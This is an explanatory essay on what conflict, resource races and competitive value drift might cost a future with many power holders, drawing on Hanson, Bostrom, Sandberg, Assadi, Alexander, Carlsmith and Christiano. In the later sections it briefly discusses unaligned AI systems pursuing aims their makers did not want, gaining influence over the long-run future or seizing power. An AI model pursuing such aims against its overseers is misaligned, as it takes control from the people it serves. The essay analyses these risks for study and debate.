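# What conflict, competition and waste would cost a future with many holders of power

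## The question and the ideas it rests on

A multipolar future is one in which several parties hold lasting power and none can impose its will on the rest. Such a future might lose some of its potential value because the parties fight, arm against one another, or rush to claim resources before others do. Advanced AI may determine how many such parties there are. It could also give them the labour and engineering to reach other galaxies, which would put far more resources at stake than states have ever fought over.

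Suppose that two groups each have advanced AI and an equal stock of matter and energy. A galaxy two million light years away belongs to nobody, whoever arrives first will keep it, and no court or stronger power has authority over either group. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, works out how fast such groups could travel. A group makes probes from a fraction f of the mass it commits and converts the rest into energy to drive them. If the conversion is perfect, the probes move at c√(1 − f²), where c is the speed of light. If half the mass goes into probes, they travel at 87 per cent of light speed and arrive after about 2.3 million years. If the group puts only a tenth into probes and converts the other nine tenths into energy, they travel at 99.5 per cent of light speed and arrive some 300,000 years sooner. These figures leave out what it takes to slow down on arrival.

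So a group that burns more than its rival takes the galaxy. If both burn more, they still arrive together, but each with a fifth of the probes it could have sent. Physics allows the two to split the galaxy and travel more slowly, but they have no one to enforce such an agreement.

### Power holders and singletons

A power holder is a person, group, state or AI system that independently controls a share of the resources shaping the long-term future. Today there are many. In *Extreme power concentration*, a survey for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company as much as 1 per cent, though almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. AI could reduce the number of power holders. A small group with a large AI workforce would no longer need the cooperation of thousands of people,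 and a developer whose systems speed up their own improvement might get far ahead of all its competitors. Hadshar also lists forces that work against concentration, such as commercial competition that keeps strong models in many hands. It is therefore uncertain how many holders will remain after the transition, and there could be only one.

That outcome is usually called a singleton, a term that covers much more than rule by one person. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent internal and external threats to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including who gets which territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify, as would a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background conditions, such as security, and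 that people hardly noticed from day to day. Even a moral code could qualify. If it required its followers to favour one another, and enough people followed it and could check on each other, holdouts would gain by joining, and the code would eventually govern everybody.

Bostrom adds that a singleton may contain an enormous variety of agents with their own disparate goals, much as a liberal state does. If the two groups had a rule that neither could break, under which each got half the galaxy and an early launch forfeited the claim, they would live in a singleton as far as the galaxy is concerned, while still pursuing their own aims. A future can thus have a great many power holders and still be a singleton, provided that something binds them. Nothing binds the power holders in a multipolar future. Plurality contrasts most sharply with rule by one, which is narrower than a singleton because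 a single party's aims decide what happens everywhere.

Whether a government counts as a singleton also depends on distance. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within its reach. Two singletons could exist at the same time if they were too far apart ever to affect each other. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

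### How much there is to divide

The amount at stake is finite, and cosmologists can estimate it. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, a study of the limits physics sets on spacefaring civilisations, Ord (2021) calculates that a signal sent from Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach anything within a sphere whose edge is now 16.5 billion light years away. The sphere holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those astronomers can currently observe, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The reachable universe, meaning the galaxies that probes launched from here could ever reach, is smaller still if the probes are slow. Volume is proportional to the cube of distance, so probes travelling at a tenth of light speed would reach only a thousandth of the matter.

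The limit comes from the expansion of space. Gravity holds each galaxy group together, but the distances between groups are growing at an accelerating rate. If distances have grown by a factor a since today, a light ray that crosses one light year of actual space covers only 1/a light years on a map of the galaxies drawn at today's scale. In the standard model of cosmology, a eventually grows exponentially, doubling about every 12 billion years. Each doubling period then adds half as much map distance as the one before it, so the total approaches a finite limit, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches 2. A constant doubling time of 12 billion years would give a limit of about 17 billion light years, and Ord's fuller calculation gives 16.5 billion. Galaxies beyond that distance recede too fast for anything ever to catch them.

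*The Expanding Universe* (Davis 2025), a more recent textbook account, puts the boundary in the same place, at a redshift of about 1.8. Light now arriving from galaxies at that distance has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. The boundary exists only because the expansion is accelerating, and the physics of that acceleration is not fully settled, despite the precise figures. Davis reports hints, from exploding stars and the large-scale spacing of galaxies, that dark energy (whatever drives the acceleration) may vary over time. Modest variation would change little. If dark energy weakened enough to stop the acceleration, the boundary would disappear, and with it this limit on how many galaxies could eventually be reached.

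On Ord's figures, cosmic expansion carries about three galaxies a year out of reach, or one part in five billion of the total. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent, and waiting a hundred million years about 2 per cent. Someone who owned everything could spend a very long time improving the probes, or thinking about what the galaxies are for, and lose almost nothing. In the example, whichever of the two groups waits loses the galaxy to the other, so nearly all the pressure to hurry comes from the rival.

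The frontier phase, when parties are still reaching and claiming resources, would be long. Travellers moving at a constant speed would reach half of the galaxies accessible to them in 30 billion years and 99 per cent in 100 billion. After roughly 150 billion years, each galaxy group will be permanently cut off from the others, making wars and races between groups impossible.

Contact with home fails much earlier than that for the far settlements. Even at light speed, a traveller who goes more than halfway to the edge can never return or get a message back, and Ord counts only about 2 billion of the 20 billion galaxies inside the halfway mark. Slower expansion does not prevent this. According to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), if a civilisation spreads at about 26 per cent of light speed, half of its final volume will be too far out to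 signal the home galaxy. Sandberg argues that the parties cannot enforce coordination over such distances, so the waste could be major if they set no ground rules, or bad ones, before they lose contact. A common authority is therefore hard to add later, and the first probes would have to carry its rules.

### Three kinds of loss

Three things could go wrong between the two groups, and they differ in what would be lost and who would notice.

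Destruction is the familiar cost of conflict. One group attacks another's launch sites before its space probes leave, the other strikes back, people die, and perhaps nobody settles the galaxy. At the extreme, a war with powerful enough weapons ends in extinction. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, an essay on how many power holders would be best, describes a stranger possibility in which a reckless power holder tries to extort concessions by threatening to trigger a collapse of the physical vacuum, which would destroy the universe. The essay considers it rather unlikely that any single actor could destroy value on that scale.

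Resources are dissipated when parties use them up to win or keep a share, so that they serve nobody's final aims. This can happen without violence. The extra fuel in the example is dissipation because both groups burn it and neither gains ground on the other. Economists call such a situation a contest, in which parties spend what they cannot recover to raise their chance or share of a prize. An arms race works the same way, and Bostrom points out that it uses up resources even when no war follows. A sole owner would also have to send some probes and burn fuel to move them, so only the excess over what that owner would have spent counts as dissipation. This makes dissipation harder to measure than it first appears.

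Value displacement happens when competition favours aims that the founders never wanted, and it can happen without anything being destroyed. Suppose one of the groups wins the galaxy and lets each settlement found the next. Settlements that spend on music or on their residents' comfort launch late. Those that spend only on launching reach the next star first, and after enough rounds their descendants hold almost everything. The galaxy is then full and busy, but the founders would consider it lost. Bostrom sees no firm reason to suppose that evolutionary pressures will always push in desirable directions. The number of rounds matters a good deal, because selection has few chances to act when probes cross vast distances in a few long jumps. Some drift would also occur without any rival. Ord observes that the values of a civilisation lasting billions of years might change until its original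 aims fail, and finds it unclear whether that would generally be for the better. Only the part of the drift that competition causes should be counted here.

Destruction and dissipation can be counted, at least in principle, in lives, stars or units of energy, but displacement can be counted only after someone specifies whose values to judge it by. Dissipation can also depend on whose values are used. Forethought imagines holders of power, which it calls locusts, who value expanding through space as quickly as possible for its own sake and so would consider the fuel burnt in a race well used.

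### What the loss has to be compared with

Losses from rivalry have to be weighed against what many holders of power would add over a sole ruler, so even a large loss would not by itself show that many holders are worse. If a sole ruler would have used the galaxies about as well as many holders would, losing a tenth of them to rivalry is enough to make many holders the worse outcome. If the sole ruler would have put nearly all of them to some worthless use, many holders could be better even after losing half. Estimates of the loss and the gain are both uncertain, so the point at which they cancel is uncertain too.

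A future with many holders of power could also have advantages. Bostrom, who sets out the advantages of a singleton, grants that with a bad one "all the eggs are in one basket". When a state ruins itself today, its neighbours may overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people that life can be different, but a bad singleton would have no neighbours. Forethought adds that power holders who disagree may reflect better on their own values, and that they can engage in moral trade, meaning exchanges that improve the world according to each party's differing moral views. It also notes that extreme concentration of power is unfair and often comes about illegitimately, such as through coups. These last two objections apply however well the ruler would use the stars, and a comparison of total value leaves them out.

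Rule by a single power, or singleton, also has drawbacks, which reduce the net loss from plurality. Some singletons would be heavily bureaucratic. Trying to create one by force, in a world where others can resist, might start the war it was supposed to prevent. The comparison also depends on the kind of singleton. A multipolar future looks worse next to a world republic that shares out the galaxies fairly than next to a dictator with narrow tastes, so two people who agree on how much rivals would waste may still disagree about whether plurality is worth that waste.

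Writers on the question fall roughly into three camps. The first expects the loss to be large, either because an open race to colonise space uses up most of the resources it reaches, as the economist Robin Hanson's model predicts, or because long competition gradually eliminates what people care about, a danger Bostrom stresses. The second expects the waste to be small compared with the resources within reach, and to end once space is settled. Sandberg's calculations lend support to this view. The third, which includes Forethought, takes the risk of conflict seriously but holds that a future with many power holders is worth it.

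## The view that an open race burns most of what it reaches

The claim that an open race for space would use up most of what it reaches came from an attempt to explain why astronomers have found no aliens. Astronomers had mostly relied on hunches about what advanced societies would want, such as that life fills every niche it can, or that only peaceful civilisations last long enough to spread. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) looked for an explanation that did not depend on what most colonists want. If colonists spread without a common authority, the fastest will hold the frontier whatever the others prefer, and an economist can work out how the fastest must behave from the resources they must use.

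Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A seed is a craft carrying what it needs to build an industry from local materials. It lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches its own seeds towards oases farther out.

### What Hanson assumes

Hanson assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, so the first seed to land at one keeps it. He thinks such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of light speed. He also assumes that colonists differ in their aims, or that their aims change over the generations, and that each colony is free to act on its own. Descendants must also resemble their ancestors for selection to work in this way, and the process has to run long enough that no group at the front could still pull ahead by behaving differently.

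Hanson's remaining assumptions mostly keep the mathematics manageable. He assumes that technology has stopped improving, that a seed gets one attempt at landing, and that it flies much farther than the distance between neighbouring oases. He also assumes that all oases are alike, though he later allows for several types and finds that most of his results still hold.

### Why the front moves as fast as it can

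The central quantity is generational growth, the number of seeds from one colony that can be expected to survive the trip to the next stop:

G = R / (C · A)

R is the amount of resources a colony has accumulated by launch, minus what it used to build the launch facility. C is the amount of resources each seed requires, so R/C is the number of seeds launched. A is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one, on average, to survive the journey. R rises with the time spent growing at the stop, and A rises with the distance flown. Each generation covers a distance x in a time T, which includes growing and flying, so the lineage advances at an average speed of x/T.

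Suppose that colonists at the front have a G of 10, so each colony founds ten more. They could trade some of that surplus for speed by launching sooner with fewer seeds, or by aiming farther and accepting heavier losses. Any lineage that does this while keeping G above 1 pulls ahead and still grows in number. Those who kept the surplus fall behind and begin to find the oases ahead of them occupied. The same reasoning applies to the new leaders until their G falls to 1, because a lineage with a G below 1 shrinks every generation until it dies out.

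A stable front therefore consists of colonists who travel at the highest speed, x/T, that keeps G from falling below 1. At that speed they have no surplus, so G equals 1 and A equals R/C. On average, one of the seeds a colony launches founds a new colony, however many it launches.

These invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Each seed takes 10 units of resources to build and flies at half the speed of light, and nine seeds in ten fail over every ten light years. For one seed to survive, a colony must launch 10 seeds to cross ten light years, 100 to cross twenty and 1,000 to cross thirty. It has enough resources to build 10 seeds after 60 years of growth, 100 after 80 years and 1,000 after 110. By then it has used the best materials, so it can't build 10,000 until year 200. The table gives, for each launch date, the flight on which exactly one seed survives.

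| Years of growth | Seeds launched | Distance flown (light years) | Years per generation | Average speed (% of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 12.5 |
| 80 | 100 | 20 | 120 | 16.7 |
| 110 | 1,000 | 30 | 170 | 17.6 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 40 | 280 | 14.3 |

Of these four strategies, growing for 110 years and flying thirty light years is the fastest. Colonists who leave earlier give up growth that is still rapid, and those who stay longer gain too few extra seeds for the years they wait. This fits Hanson's general result that if seeds fail at a constant rate per light year, colonists at the front launch only after local growth has begun to slow.

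If a lineage also launches 1,000 seeds after 110 years but aims only twenty light years out, ten seeds survive instead of one, and its numbers can multiply tenfold each generation while there are free stars. But it advances at 13.3 per cent of light speed, and after 10,000 years it is about 430 light years behind. A lineage that spends nine tenths of its resources on living well can launch only 100 seeds after the same 110 years, so it too must aim twenty light years out, and it falls behind at the same rate.

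The winning colony has used 10,000 units to settle one star. An owner with no rivals could settle a star ten light years away with ten seeds, using 100 units. On these numbers, 99 per cent of what the colonists at the front use is dissipation, since it only gets them ahead of other colonists. Hanson does not estimate the share of a galaxy that would be lost this way. That share depends on how fast colonies can grow and how many seeds fail, which nobody knows because the technology does not exist yet.

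Better technology would not leave these colonists any richer. If engineers halved the rate at which seeds fail per light year, the number needed for one survivor would fall to its square root, from 1,000 to about 32 on a flight of thirty light years. Colonists would then be willing to put up to 32 times as many resources into each improved seed. In Hanson's larger example, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth a million that fail at half the rate, or a thousand that fail at a quarter of the rate. If the improvement takes fewer resources than that, competition leads colonists to use the saving for more speed. G stays at 1 at the front, so whatever a colony there can gather quickly still goes into the next launch.

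### What the fire leaves

Hanson compares the front to a wildfire that turns most of the easy kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. This is a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests, and many readers have thought he meant that everything burns. In an email in *Burning Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1999) answered a reader who could not see what colonists would use up. He explained that the model predicts the loss of resources that let a seed grow quickly into a site able to launch more seeds. If seeds grow faster on comets than on asteroids, the front might leave systems with many asteroids and few comets. Starlight, the bulk of the stars and the great clouds of gas could remain, because harvesting them would take too long to help anyone in a race.

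Hanson needed to explain a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which had found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1 per cent of each star's light. This was hard to reconcile with earlier predictions that a wave of colonists would exhaust everything in its path. In his model, a wave could have passed through long ago and left the sky looking much as it does. This is weak support for the model, since Hanson grants that the sky is not puzzling if civilisations that spread between stars almost never arise. He listed observations that would be stronger evidence, including a distant wall of fresh colonisation, fewer local resources for fast growth than physics predicts, and the wreckage of failed seeds. None of these had been tested when he wrote.

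How much of the future is lost also depends on what happens to colonists who fall behind the front, because most of the colonised volume will eventually lie far behind it. Many fall behind through bad luck alone. They find the good oases occupied, so they stay longer at each stop and accept poorer sites. They still refuse sites where growth is too slow, and some oases never get a colony. If a mass launch has stripped an oasis, the few people who remain want to leave as soon as they can. In the 1998 paper, the interior is therefore quiet and nearly empty, with large resources that nobody uses. This is also a loss, but it differs from dissipation because the resources still exist.

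Hanson allows that colonists with different aims might follow in slower waves and live on the resources the first wave passed over. If such a wave starts from the same origin and moves at well below 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it will have covered well under half the volume that the first wave has, because volume grows with the cube of distance. A later wave could also start from first-wave colonists whose preferences have changed, who would already be spread through the region. In his 1999 email he allowed that third and fourth waves might follow, and said that space eventually fills with life that stays for a long time.

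Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) goes further in this direction, describing life near the front a million years from now. After hundreds of thousands of years of racing, the colonists there live as most wild animals do, with almost nothing to spare for luxuries. Hanson adds that they can still find value and happiness in their lives, and that he means neither to praise this world nor to warn against it. Far behind them, he expects the interior to change "from dead and empty to lively and full" if colonists now and then divert a tiny fraction of an oasis's resources to people who give up the chase and stay. A few such people at every oasis would soon develop the interior. Even if they stayed at only a few oases, their descendants could resettle the rest.

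Competition at the front selects against colonies that leave anyone behind, but Hanson says this selection is weak. With the invented numbers, a colony that sets aside 1 per cent of its resources launches 990 seeds instead of 1,000, which shortens its best flight by about 0.04 light years. After a million years, its descendants are about 170 light years behind the leaders, while the front has moved 176,000. A lineage could keep setting resources aside for a very long time before selection removed it.

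Those who stay can also keep what they have. Hanson assumes that taking even a moderately developed oasis would use far more resources than it would yield, although long-range weapons might destroy one with little effort. The first people to settle at an oasis could therefore hold it indefinitely. Their character would depend on whatever habits of staying put their ancestors happened to carry, which Hanson calls somewhat arbitrary. So for most of the volume the loss may be value displacement, in which people use the stars, but in ways that the original power holders had no part in choosing. That could be nearly as bad as burning the resources or hardly bad at all, depending on whose values we judge it by.

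Whether the race burns most of what it reaches depends on how much of an oasis colonists can quickly convert into seeds. The Sun holds more than 99 per cent of the solar system's mass, so if a racing colony can use only planets, comets and asteroids before it must launch, nearly all the mass survives. Colonists could burn the star too if some technology could turn all of it into launch energy within decades.

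### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

In 2008 Hanson claimed only that there was at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants. He offered the analysis as a baseline for comparing other scenarios. Some of his assumptions matter much more than others.

The conclusion depends most heavily on the absence of property rights. Within days of the paper's release, the programmer Wei Dai asked what would change if someone could enforce them. Hanson (1998) replied in an email, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, that rights could only slow colonisation down, since without them it already runs at the fastest sustainable speed. Anyone who broke the rules and slipped ahead would then be very hard to catch, and the resources needed to catch them would rise roughly exponentially with the length of their lead. With the invented numbers, likewise,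 each additional ten light years of flight takes ten times as many seeds. Secure rights would make thrift possible but would not guarantee it. Hanson wrote that behaviour would then depend on what the actors valued, and that he was not sure how to predict this.

Dai also suggested that colonists of common ancestry might hold large regions and keep order among themselves. Hanson objected that the colonists in each region would still fear falling behind their neighbours. Dai (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, answered that this pressure would apply only at the borders, so the interiors might stay relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last long, and said that settling the question would require a model.

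The exchange stopped there, but it matters for a future with only a few power holders. If each of them controls a wide sector of the sky and can control its own colonists, most of the frontier lies inside somebody's sector, and only the edges are open to a rival. How far inwards the pressure reaches depends on how quickly a neighbour that gets ahead can spread sideways. With thousands of independent holders, or with holders who cannot control their own colonists, almost everywhere is close to an edge, and Hanson's original reasoning applies again.

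Timing limits what any authority can do. Hanson argues in the 2008 chapter that while the economy around Earth is still growing and inventing quickly, later and richer expeditions could overrun colonists who defied the rules. Such reprisals become difficult once growth at home slows, and threats and rewards from the centre no longer influence colonists when enough different kinds of them are far enough away. His earlier result is that colonists should not leave in earnest until growth slows, which would leave time to agree on rules before the race begins. However, that result applies only if the earliest colonists behave roughly as those at a mature front would. In a later post, *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson suggests that a world government might ban distant colonies to keep its other rules from unravelling, and that one sustained escape could undo the ban.

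Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* examines futures that are shaped by competition and that almost nobody would have chosen. It lists three conditions that could prevent such an outcome: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defenders. A defensive advantage helps less at the frontier than elsewhere. In the 2008 chapter, whoever holds an oasis has that advantage, but the race still happens because the prizes are oases that nobody holds yet. Easy defence lets settled people ignore the competition, but it doesn't protect a claim on a star that the claimant has not reached. Assadi also describes the end state of Hanson's 1998 model more starkly than Hanson later did, as a universe that may come to be dominated by agents whose main goal is to reproduce themselves. The passage on those who stay behind suggests a much more varied result for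 the interior.

The number of generations matters almost as much as property rights. Sandberg observes that Hanson's model has so many generations because its settlement distances are small. Hanson made this explicit in 2008 by assuming that no seed can reliably cross a million light years in one voyage. On the invented numbers, a lineage that spends half its resources on itself flies 27 light years per generation and moves at 16.5 per cent of light speed. When the leaders have made ten hops, it is about 20 light years behind, which is less than a single hop, and selection has barely begun to separate it from them. After 3,000 hops, roughly enough to cross a galaxy the size of ours, it is about 6,000 light years behind and dropped out of the front long before.

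If probes can fly directly from one galaxy to another, the founders' aims determine what happens between galaxies, and selection can operate only within each galaxy. But groups still have an incentive to race even when there are few generations. The two groups racing for a single galaxy burn fuel on one flight because each wants the galaxy, not because of selection. Selection explains why everyone at the front would eventually behave as if only speed mattered. Economists use models of contests to study the separate question of how much parties burn when they also care about what they keep.

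Selection also requires differences among colonists. The argument in Hanson's 2008 chapter requires enough variety among them and enough stability from one generation to the next, and he notes that one or two lineages determined to win no matter what would be enough, given enough generations. It is uncertain whether new variety would keep arising. When a correspondent proposed in 1998 that mutation would turn some pioneers into squatters who stay put, Hanson found it plausible but said it was unclear how much such entities would mutate. Assadi points out that advanced AI systems with digital error correction might preserve complex values indefinitely, and that their operators might reset any that drifted. If copying were that exact, selection could act only on the differences that existed at departure. Colonists sent out by a single authority with one set of aims might have almost none, whereas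 those in a multipolar future would differ from the first launch.

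## The view that long competition displaces what people value

Colonists in Hanson's race fall behind if they spend much on living well. The same pressure could operate in a settled economy where nobody burns resources to get ahead. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considered a population of digital minds that can copy and alter themselves. Some spend part of their income on leisure, humour, art or friendship, while others put everything into acquiring resources and making more copies. He argued that the second group could gradually take over. Evolution would then keep producing complex and intelligent organisations while eliminating every kind of being that people care about.

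Suppose everyone earns 4 per cent a year on what they own. The music lovers spend half of that on music and company, so their holdings grow by 2 per cent a year. The workers reinvest everything but begin with only a thousandth of all wealth. After about 360 years they own as much as the music lovers, and about 240 years later they own 99 per cent of all wealth.

By then the music lovers own over 100,000 times what they started with, and their smaller share starts to hurt them only when growth runs out. If they have to rent space or bid for the last free stars, the workers can outbid them, and if nobody protects their holdings, the workers can take what they own. With secure ownership they could carry on as before, but they would miss out on everything they might otherwise have claimed.

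Bostrom suggested that people enjoy play and display partly because these activities helped their ancestors, for instance by signalling health and skill in ways that were hard to fake. Minds that could inspect one another directly would have less use for such signals. In his bleakest scenario, minds hand over one function after another to specialised programs that do the job more efficiently, until no conscious subject is left to benefit from the economy, though it might still be rich and inventive.

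### What copying does to income

Minds that can copy themselves may also end up poor, whatever they would like to spend their money on. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by ems, computer emulations of particular human brains. Raising a human worker takes two decades, but adding an em only requires building a computer and copying the software. Employers keep adding copies as long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, so competition among the copies pushes wages down towards the price of hardware, energy and cooling.

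Suppose output starts at 64 times what it costs to run everyone. Output doubles every four years, which is very fast by historical standards, but the population doubles every year.

| Year | Output | Population | Output per mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 4 | 128 | 16 | 8 |
| 8 | 256 | 256 | 1 |

Running one mind for a year costs one unit, so average income falls from 64 times subsistence to bare subsistence in eight years, even though output quadruples. After that, the population can grow only as fast as output. Faster economic growth doesn't prevent the fall if copying speeds up too. If output doubled every year and the population every month, the same fall would take about six and a half months.

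Even if only one mind in a thousand makes copies, average income falls to subsistence, after about 21 years instead of eight. Wages also fall for the minds that make no copies, because they sell the same kind of labour as the copies.

The table divides output equally, which a real economy would not do. Someone who owns land, computers or a star can live well on the rent while wages collapse, as long as they don't divide the rent among a growing number of copies. The argument therefore allows for a future with a few rich power holders and a vast population at subsistence. Competition would then threaten the owners' aims more slowly, through rivals who save more than they do, as in the case of the music lovers.

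Assadi gives a reason to think that the past two centuries of rising wages, which make the argument seem out of date, are unusual. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then bring it back down to subsistence. The modern era would then be a brief interval between two Malthusian eras, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply.

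A life at subsistence need not be miserable, at least for a digital mind. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2017) warns readers against imagining how they themselves would feel if they worked constantly and never saw their families again. What matters is how the workers would feel, and selection could push that in either direction. Assadi notes that digital minds might evolve to enjoy their work more or to be more afraid of doing it badly, since either could make them more productive. We can use the mathematics of copying to predict their income, but not which of these they would feel.

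### Futures that nobody chose

The blogger Scott Alexander described a general form of the problem in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Wherever people compete for one thing, some can improve their chances by giving up something else they value. Those who refuse lose their place. Once everyone has made the same sacrifice, nobody is further ahead than before, and all are worse off.

In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the combined waste wipes out the whole profit. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If everyone runs one, each farm makes $700. A farmer who switches his off makes $999 while the rest make $699, and if the others follow him one by one, they all earn nothing again.

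Assadi thinks that competition of this sort has decided the course of history at least once, when farming replaced hunting and gathering. Farmers got more food from the same land, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory with hunter-gatherers. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they replaced, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen the change if asked.

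He calls this an evolutionary future, one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The world must differ persistently and significantly from what the dominant parties would have brought about if they could have decided beforehand. A compromise that leaves each of them somewhat dissatisfied does not count, and neither does competition that someone set up for a purpose, such as a market or an election. So a multipolar future is evolutionary only if the power holders cannot keep to any course they would have agreed on.

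The definition does not require the result to be bad, either. Assadi uses a separate term, value erosion, for cases where competition permanently leaves the future drastically worse than it could have been. He finds this plausible because being good and being competitive are different properties, and it would be surprising if they matched perfectly. But much of what is good in the present world came out of evolution, so he leaves open how bad an unchosen future would be.

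There is also evidence that competition doesn't decide everything. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer and they could gain economically by relaxing the rules. Some constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries without obviously being the most competitive. He suggests that technology has lately changed too fast for selection to catch up. A practice that is advantageous with one technology has little time to spread before the next arrives. If technology stopped improving, the best-adapted practices could spread everywhere and then stay, because nothing new would replace them.

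As for how likely this is, Assadi argues from his three conditions for preventing it. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

He gives no estimates of his own. Someone who gives each condition an even chance of holding if the earlier ones fail should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5 per cent or more. To get it below 1 per cent, they would need to be nearly 80 per cent confident at every step. These figures apply only if humanity survives and AI systems acting against everyone's wishes do not seize power first. They also depend on nothing else being able to relieve the pressure, which is hard to be sure of over billions of years. The conditions must also hold for a very long time, because a world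 government that broke up after a million years would have governed only a small part of the future.

### Two problems that look alike

The farmers on Alexander's lake would all sign a binding agreement to run their filters. An agreement might also help Bostrom's digital minds. If they all took the same day off each week, they could rest without any of them gaining on the others. But the minds that don't want to rest would refuse the agreement because they would gain nothing from it.

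In July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk centered on this difference, titled *Can goodness compete?* He began by setting aside two easier versions of the question. The first is whether human workers can compete with advanced AI, and he thinks that in the long run they cannot. But human aims could survive in an economy where no human works, because people's values can direct work that others do, as when parents hire a guard to protect their children. The second is how to get AI systems to pursue the aims their owners intend, which is the subject of AI alignment research. If good aims are harder to specify than bad ones, people with good aims are at a disadvantage, but better engineering could remove it.

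Even if engineers solve both problems, Carlsmith thinks that two others would remain, and that Alexander's essay does not distinguish them clearly enough. The first is competition that leaves every participant worse off, as on the lake or in an arms race. He is fairly optimistic about this one because every party would like a way out and better technology may make promises easier to keep. The second, which he considers the hardest, arises when some values win because of their content, even if nobody wastes anything by accident. No agreement can fix this, because the winners already have what they want.

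### Copying the most competitive strategy

Most attempts to show that this harder problem is manageable rely on an idea from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers people competing with unaligned AI, meaning AI systems with aims their makers did not want. The assumption is that whatever strategy such an AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources can use an analogous one and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, so that they can use it later for whatever they turn out to want.

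If the music lovers put off their concerts and reinvest everything, their holdings also grow by 4 per cent, and they keep 99.9 per cent of all wealth for as long as they do so. When the competition ends, they can resume the concerts with almost all the wealth in the economy. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with paperclips would likewise behave identically until the last step.

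The name comes from a proof about board games in which an extra move never hurts. The player who goes second in such a game cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. The argument also applies to two equal parties dividing a fixed prize. If one had a strategy that always won more than half, the other could adopt it, and they cannot both get more than half. The argument can be extended to unequal parties. Suppose unaligned AI starts with 1 per cent of all resources and people with 99. People could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and using its strategy, and by symmetry each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI.

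Assadi considers a group that competes ruthlessly until its rivals can no longer threaten it and then turns to what it cares about. This works only if holding territory eventually takes few resources, which may or may not be true in space, and if people will give up present enjoyment for benefits far in the future. The group's values might also change along the way. If music lovers gave up concerts for six centuries to save resources, their descendants might come to value saving for its own sake. Carlsmith worries about this too, because anyone who comes to value growth for itself gains a small advantage over those who still regard it as a means.

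In the discussion of Christiano's post, Dai, who had questioned Hanson's model two decades earlier, objected that even if people obtained equal influence, they could still do badly if speed matters or if they misuse what they have. He also doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. An AI system that respects its owner's wishes will also act on the owner's mistaken wishes, whereas a rival system planning for itself has no owner to slow it down. Christiano replied that such an assistant could aim at what its owner would want on reflection, including staying in control of resources whose usefulness the owner can't judge. Dai and another commenter still found this hard to define.

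Christiano conceded that people who care less about the distant future than their rivals do will end up with less influence over it, but he regarded this as a one-time disadvantage. Dai answered that even a one-time disadvantage could lose much of the universe's potential value. Christiano added that some people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. He had meant the assumption as a premise for arguments about whether particular AI designs would turn out well, and it remains unproven.

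### What a cautious party cannot copy

The symmetry argument depends on a fixed prize. If the parties can destroy the prize, the game is no longer zero-sum, because one party's loss need not be another's gain. A party willing to risk ruin then has a strategy that a more cautious one cannot use.

Suppose two power holders, one of them cautious, each own half of a galaxy, or 50 units. The other demands 10 units from the cautious one and threatens to start a confrontation if refused. The confrontation would have a 30 per cent chance of destroying everything and would otherwise change nothing. The cautious holder keeps 40 units if it gives in and an average of 35 if it refuses, so it gives in if it believes the threat. It would have no reason to believe a rival with aims like its own, since carrying out the threat would also leave that rival with an average of 35 units instead of a certain 50.

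But suppose the rival has a single project that needs 60 units, and considers 50 units no better than none. It loses nothing by carrying out its threat, so the threat is credible. If the cautious holder makes the same threat, it will be bluffing, and the rival wouldn't mind losing 50 units anyway. A firm policy of refusing to give in would discourage bluffers, but this rival isn't bluffing, so the policy would lead to the confrontation. The two therefore settle at 60 and 40. They destroy nothing, but the reckless holder ends up with a fifth more than it began with, and the cautious one could not have done the same without giving up its own aims.

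No one knows how common such rivals would be. Values under which half a galaxy is worthless are unusual, and a holder that only pretends to have them takes a real risk if its rival refuses. But less extreme values can also give a holder an advantage. Whoever minds ruin less can make somewhat larger demands, and a party that cares about the people a war would kill minds ruin more than one that cares only about its own territory.

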